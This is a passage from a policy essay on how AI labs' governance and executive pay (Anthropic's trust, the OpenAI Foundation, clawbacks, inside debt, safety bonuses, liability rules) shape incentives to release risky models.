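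Employees might well vote for caution, and the founders' share won't last forever. It lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, though he considers it a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. As of October, its members were a global health executive, a national security expert, an economist and a physicist.

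Outsiders can't fully check any of this, because the agreement that governs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was still secret shortly before the listing (Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026). An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust. loops found no such power in the company's charter and inferred that, if it exists, it must be in the unpublished agreement.

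The OpenAI Foundation has stronger formal powers, though it also has a financial interest of its own. It appoints and removes every director of the company, and its safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
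|---|---|---|
| Company directors it chooses | Four of seven | All |
| Its own stake in the company | None | 26% |
| Power over a release | Indirect, through directors | Its safety committee can halt one |
| How people with shares could influence it | Staff may vote on one of its four directors | Many of its directors also sit on the company's board |

At the $852 billion valuation, a decision that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the foundation about $22 billion. The foundation also receives more equity if the company reaches a certain valuation (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Its directors can't spend this money on themselves, so they are like a donor who has pledged everything. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that with so many people on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

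OpenAI has kept personal wealth slightly separate from the decision to proceed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI had a stricter rule in 2019, when only a minority of board members could hold financial stakes, and those members could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

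No public record shows the trust or the foundation overruling management on whether to train or release a model. A veto can have an effect without being used, because executives may drop plans they expect to be blocked. But it may also go unused because nobody dares to use it. The best-known attempt by directors without equity to overrule management, the dismissal of Altman in 2023, was reversed after five days. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides, unless the safety committee steps in.

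In Denmark, charitable foundations control several large businesses, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than others. These foundations depend on their companies for money, so a large stake needn't make an owner reckless. This may apply less to AI labs, because a brewer can usually wait a year without losing its market to a rival and a lab may not be able to.

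### Pay that people can lose later

After the 2008 crisis, regulators tried to stop bankers from collecting bonuses on profits that later turned into losses. European Union rules make banks hold back at least 40% of a senior banker's bonus, or 60% of a very large one, usually for four or five years. The bank can cancel that money if things go wrong. British banks must also be able to demand paid bonuses back, which is called a clawback, for at least seven years from the award.

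The studies are mildly encouraging. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that British banks contributed less to the risk of a financial crisis after the pay rules took effect, but that more of their chief executives left voluntarily. In a laboratory experiment for the Bank of England, Harris and colleagues found that people took less risk if they could later lose their bonus. The effect weakened when they had to hit a performance target to earn a bonus, as many executives do.

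American rules are narrower. A company listed in the United States must recover executives' bonuses that it based on financial figures it later has to correct, whoever was at fault. Anthropic has had to follow this rule since its listing. But the rule doesn't cover shares that vest simply because the executive stays, as most of the Amodeis' recent awards seem to do. It also doesn't apply to dangerous models, unless the danger makes the accounts wrong.

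People adapt to clawbacks too. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) studied companies that adopted them voluntarily. Managers did less of the accounting manipulation that could trigger a clawback, but they were more likely to hit profit targets by cutting useful spending such as research. An AI executive who could lose money over a reported safety incident might likewise try to reduce the number reported. A company could also use a broad clawback against its critics, as OpenAI's old exit terms showed, so someone outside management should decide when to use it.

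"Inside debt" is pay that works like a loan to the company, such as a pension that the company has promised but not funded. It doesn't grow when the share price rises, and the executive may lose most of it if the company fails. If a gamble has a 95% chance of raising the share price by 10% and a 5% chance of bankrupting the company, an executive with $20 million of shares gains $0.9 million on average by taking it. If the company also owes her a $20 million pension that bankruptcy would wipe out, she loses an average of $1 million on the pension, so the gamble leaves her worse off overall.

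Executives with more inside debt, such as pensions their company owes them, seem to run safer companies. Sundaram and Yermack (2007), in *Pay Me Later*, found that chief executives whose pensions were large relative to their shares managed their companies more conservatively. Cassell, Huang and colleagues (2012) linked inside debt to lower borrowing and less volatile share prices, and Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015) found that banks whose chief executives had more of it in 2006 did better in the financial crisis. Cautious people may choose cautious employers, so these studies can't show how much of the difference comes from the pay.

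A founder's fortune is too large for inside debt, such as a pension the company owes her, to work. Anthropic would have to owe someone with $20 billion in shares a pension of $18 billion to offset the same gamble. Inside debt also matters only if bankruptcy is a real possibility. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion of cash at Anthropic, which makes failure look unlikely, but he also counts about $800 billion of commitments to pay for computing power, which increase the apparent risk.

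### After a catastrophe, no one collects

A clawback can't deter an executive from risking a catastrophe that kills everyone. It works by threatening to leave her poorer than she would otherwise have been, but if she is dead she has already lost everything, and nobody is left to collect the money. Her private loss in the threshold formula is therefore the same with or without a clawback. Delaying her pay can even weaken the threat, because she has less reason to protect her bonus if she thinks there is a 20% chance that the world will end before it arrives, whatever she does.

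Clawbacks could still discourage the careless steps that make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose an executive could add $50 million to the value of her shares by skipping a month of safety tests, but would forfeit $200 million if anyone found out. She should run the tests if she thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. The clawback would work even if she had persuaded herself that the model was harmless, because she would still know whether she had run the tests.

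### Bonuses for safety

A company could also pay executives more when its models are safer. No leading AI developer appears to have published a pay plan that does this. The nearest example is Microsoft. After serious security failures, it decided in 2024 to base a third of the individual part of its top executives' bonuses on cybersecurity. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked for a smaller bonus that year and received about $5 million in cash instead of nearly $11 million. His total pay still rose 63%, to $79 million, mostly because of his stock.

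The imbalance would be far worse for an AI founder. To someone with 240 million Anthropic shares, a $5 million safety bonus is worth about as much as a two-cent rise in the share price.

A safety bonus can also rest on a misleading measure. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. The company still called 2010 its best year ever for safety and paid its executives part of their safety bonus, because its formula relied heavily on the rate of incidents, which had fallen. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to the victims' families. An AI lab that based bonuses on the number of incidents could likewise reward executives in a year with a catastrophic one.

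If executives earn more when a model passes certain safety tests, the company can improve its score without making the model safer. It can train the model on similar tests, choose easier ones or stop looking for new kinds of failure. An outside body could make this harder by picking the tests and keeping them secret. Bonuses could instead reward following a procedure, such as letting evaluators finish before a release. That would be harder to fake than low measured risk, but an executive could follow the procedure and still release a dangerous model.

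### Making owners pay for the damage

Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt, and the victims divide what is left and bear the remaining loss. They generally can't recover money that shareholders have already made by selling shares, so each Anthropic founder could keep the $280 million from the listing.

In nineteenth-century New England, bank managers could be personally liable for some of a failed bank's debts. New laws then protected the property of newly married women from their husbands' creditors, so managers who married afterwards had less to lose. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares them with managers who had married earlier. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more heavily and lost more in the depression of the 1870s, especially if the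 wives were rich. This is better evidence than most studies of pay offer, because the laws changed what managers could lose and not just who became a manager.

Unlimited liability would give founders who have kept their shares little extra reason for caution, since a disaster that bankrupted the company would already wipe out nearly everything they own. It would matter more to investors with money elsewhere. Even if victims could take everything the seven Anthropic founders hold, about $140 billion, that would cover only 1.4% of $10 trillion in damage.

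An alternative is to charge companies for risk before the worst happens. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes mandatory insurance, along with extra damages after a smaller accident if the same conduct could have caused a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. If an accident showed that a developer had run a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the extra damages would be $1 billion. The company would pay while it still could, and its shareholders would lose money even though the catastrophe hadn't occurred. But a court would have to estimate the risk, and the developer would hire experts to argue that it was tiny.

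The SAFE AI Act would move American law some way in this direction. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A victim could claim against the developer even if nobody had told the model to do harm. The developer itself would presumably still pay, so its shareholders would keep their limited liability. The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. As of 4 December 2026, it was only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

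### The cost of going first

A company that limits its own people's gains may achieve very little if it acts alone. In the earlier example of five developers and a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe, when stakes had raised every threshold to 17%, at least one developer proceeded 80% of the time. If one developer removed its staff's stakes and its threshold returned to 10%, that figure would only fall to 73%. If all five did so, it would fall to 11%. Similarly, Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would slow down with the rest of the industry but not by itself.

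A lab that gives its staff no equity might also lose the people who make it careful. A researcher with no equity to forfeit can easily accept a rival's offer, such as those Meta made in 2025. If the most money-minded researchers left, the company they joined might become more capable and less cautious. Competition between countries also puts pressure on rules about pay. In October 2025 British regulators cut the time that senior bankers must wait for their full bonuses from as long as eight years to four, partly to help London compete with other financial centres.

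Unvested shares also give staff a reason to stay through a bad year, and a shared stake gives people on different teams a reason to care whether the whole company does well. Without equity, more researchers might leave to start their own companies, which would increase the number of developers who can each decide to proceed. The unity that equity creates also let OpenAI's staff overturn their board's decision in 2023, so whether it is an advantage depends on what the staff want.

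New rules on pay, such as paying evaluators in cash instead of shares, would have little effect on the shares people already own. A company can't easily impose a cap or a clawback on founders who got their shares years ago, especially at Anthropic, where the founders control most shareholder votes. Limiting their gains would therefore require their consent or a new law. A body with the power to stop a release could restrain them without changing what they own.
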